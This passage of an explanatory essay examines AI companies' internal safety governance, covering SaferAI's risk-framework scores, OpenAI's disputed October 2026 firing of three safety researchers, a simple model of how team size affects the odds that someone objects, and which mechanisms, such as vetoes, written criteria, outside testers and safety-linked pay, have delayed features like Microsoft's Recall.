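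Independent checks were even rarer. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audits of AI risk. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, was the only one with a formal risk committee of managers and scored 90% for it, although SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The frameworks also concern catastrophic risks, so a company with a low score may still review image tools strictly. Some frameworks have changed. Anthropic's scores are based on its policy from before February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

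### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

When a company keeps its exceptions private, employees have to notice them and object. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, may affect employees' willingness to do so. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

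OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called the violations a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

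The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told, though not in writing, that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Wang said that OpenAI had granted Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site.

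On 8 October the fired OpenAI researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that they addressed it to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another council. These include the two main bodies meant to check OpenAI's leaders on safety. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

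Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company has to protect confidential information, and someone who works on safety can break a reasonable rule. None of the three accounts concerns an objection to launching a feature. A closer parallel is the vice-president who opposed ChatGPT's adult mode and whom OpenAI fired in January. The two sides also disagree about the reasons for that firing.

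But the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe could happen to them. If they don't know which rule the researchers broke, they can't tell how to avoid breaking it, so the safest choice is to share and object less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining the rules more precisely, even if privacy prevents it from discussing the individuals.

How much such fear matters depends partly on the size of the team. Suppose that everyone on a team knows about a serious fault, and each person decides independently whether to object. If each person has a probability p of objecting and the team has n people, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a trial release.

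| Chance that each person objects | Team of 10 | Team of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 66% |
| 10% | 65% | 27% |
| 3% | 26% | 9% |

When people become less willing to speak up, a large team may still have someone who objects, but a team of three, about the reported size of Grok's safety team in 2025, is less likely to. Even this assumes that members decide independently whether to object, which is optimistic because a widely reported dismissal frightens everyone at the same time. An objection also achieves nothing unless somebody with authority acts on it. OpenAI's expert testers voiced doubts about the April 2025 update, and the company launched it anyway.

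Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate. SaferAI gave the framework only 25% for protecting staff who speak up because it does not itself rule out retaliation. SaferAI did not grade the separate policy on raising concerns that the framework refers to. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, partly because they let staff report anonymously. Anonymity helps less in a small group, where the contents of a report may reveal who wrote it.

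### Which mechanisms have kept a feature off

No public case shows an independent veto keeping an AI feature off. OpenAI's board committee has the power to do so, but its chair, Zico Kolter, has not said whether it ever has. The known refusals come from internal panels at Google and Microsoft, which answered to the same executives as the product teams. Advisers without a veto have even less power. OpenAI worked on adult mode for about two months after its well-being advisers unanimously opposed it. A veto might also work without leaving a public record, because teams may drop proposals they expect the committee to refuse.

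A good example of *written criteria* involves a whole model rather than a feature. OpenAI defined a Critical level of cyber capability before Astra existed, and it slowed Astra's development when the model seemed to be reaching that level. The nearest example for a feature is GPT-4's image input, which met OpenAI's internal target for refusals before release, but no public evidence shows that an earlier, lower score had delayed the launch. Error budgets also set criteria in advance, but for ordinary software failures.

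Microsoft's public commitment to three safeguards helped to keep Recall off. The company let two planned release dates pass before releasing the feature with all three. Outsiders could check these safeguards, and a vague commitment offers much less protection than one that can be checked.

Recall is also the best evidence that *outside testers* can keep a feature switched off. The researchers who examined it acted on their own initiative, though, so Microsoft could not choose what they published. Invited testers have less freedom, and none of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. SecureBio's early tests led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so invited testers can improve a safeguard, but none are known to have kept a feature off against a company's wishes.

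There is no clear case of *pay tied to safety* keeping a feature switched off. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Later that month it presented Recall with its search data almost unprotected, so the incentive had not yet led the company to catch the fault. Microsoft postponed the feature on 13 June, the same day its president testified to a committee of the US Congress about the company's earlier security failures. Researchers, customers and lawmakers were all watching, so the executives had ample reason to delay Recall whatever their bonuses depended on.
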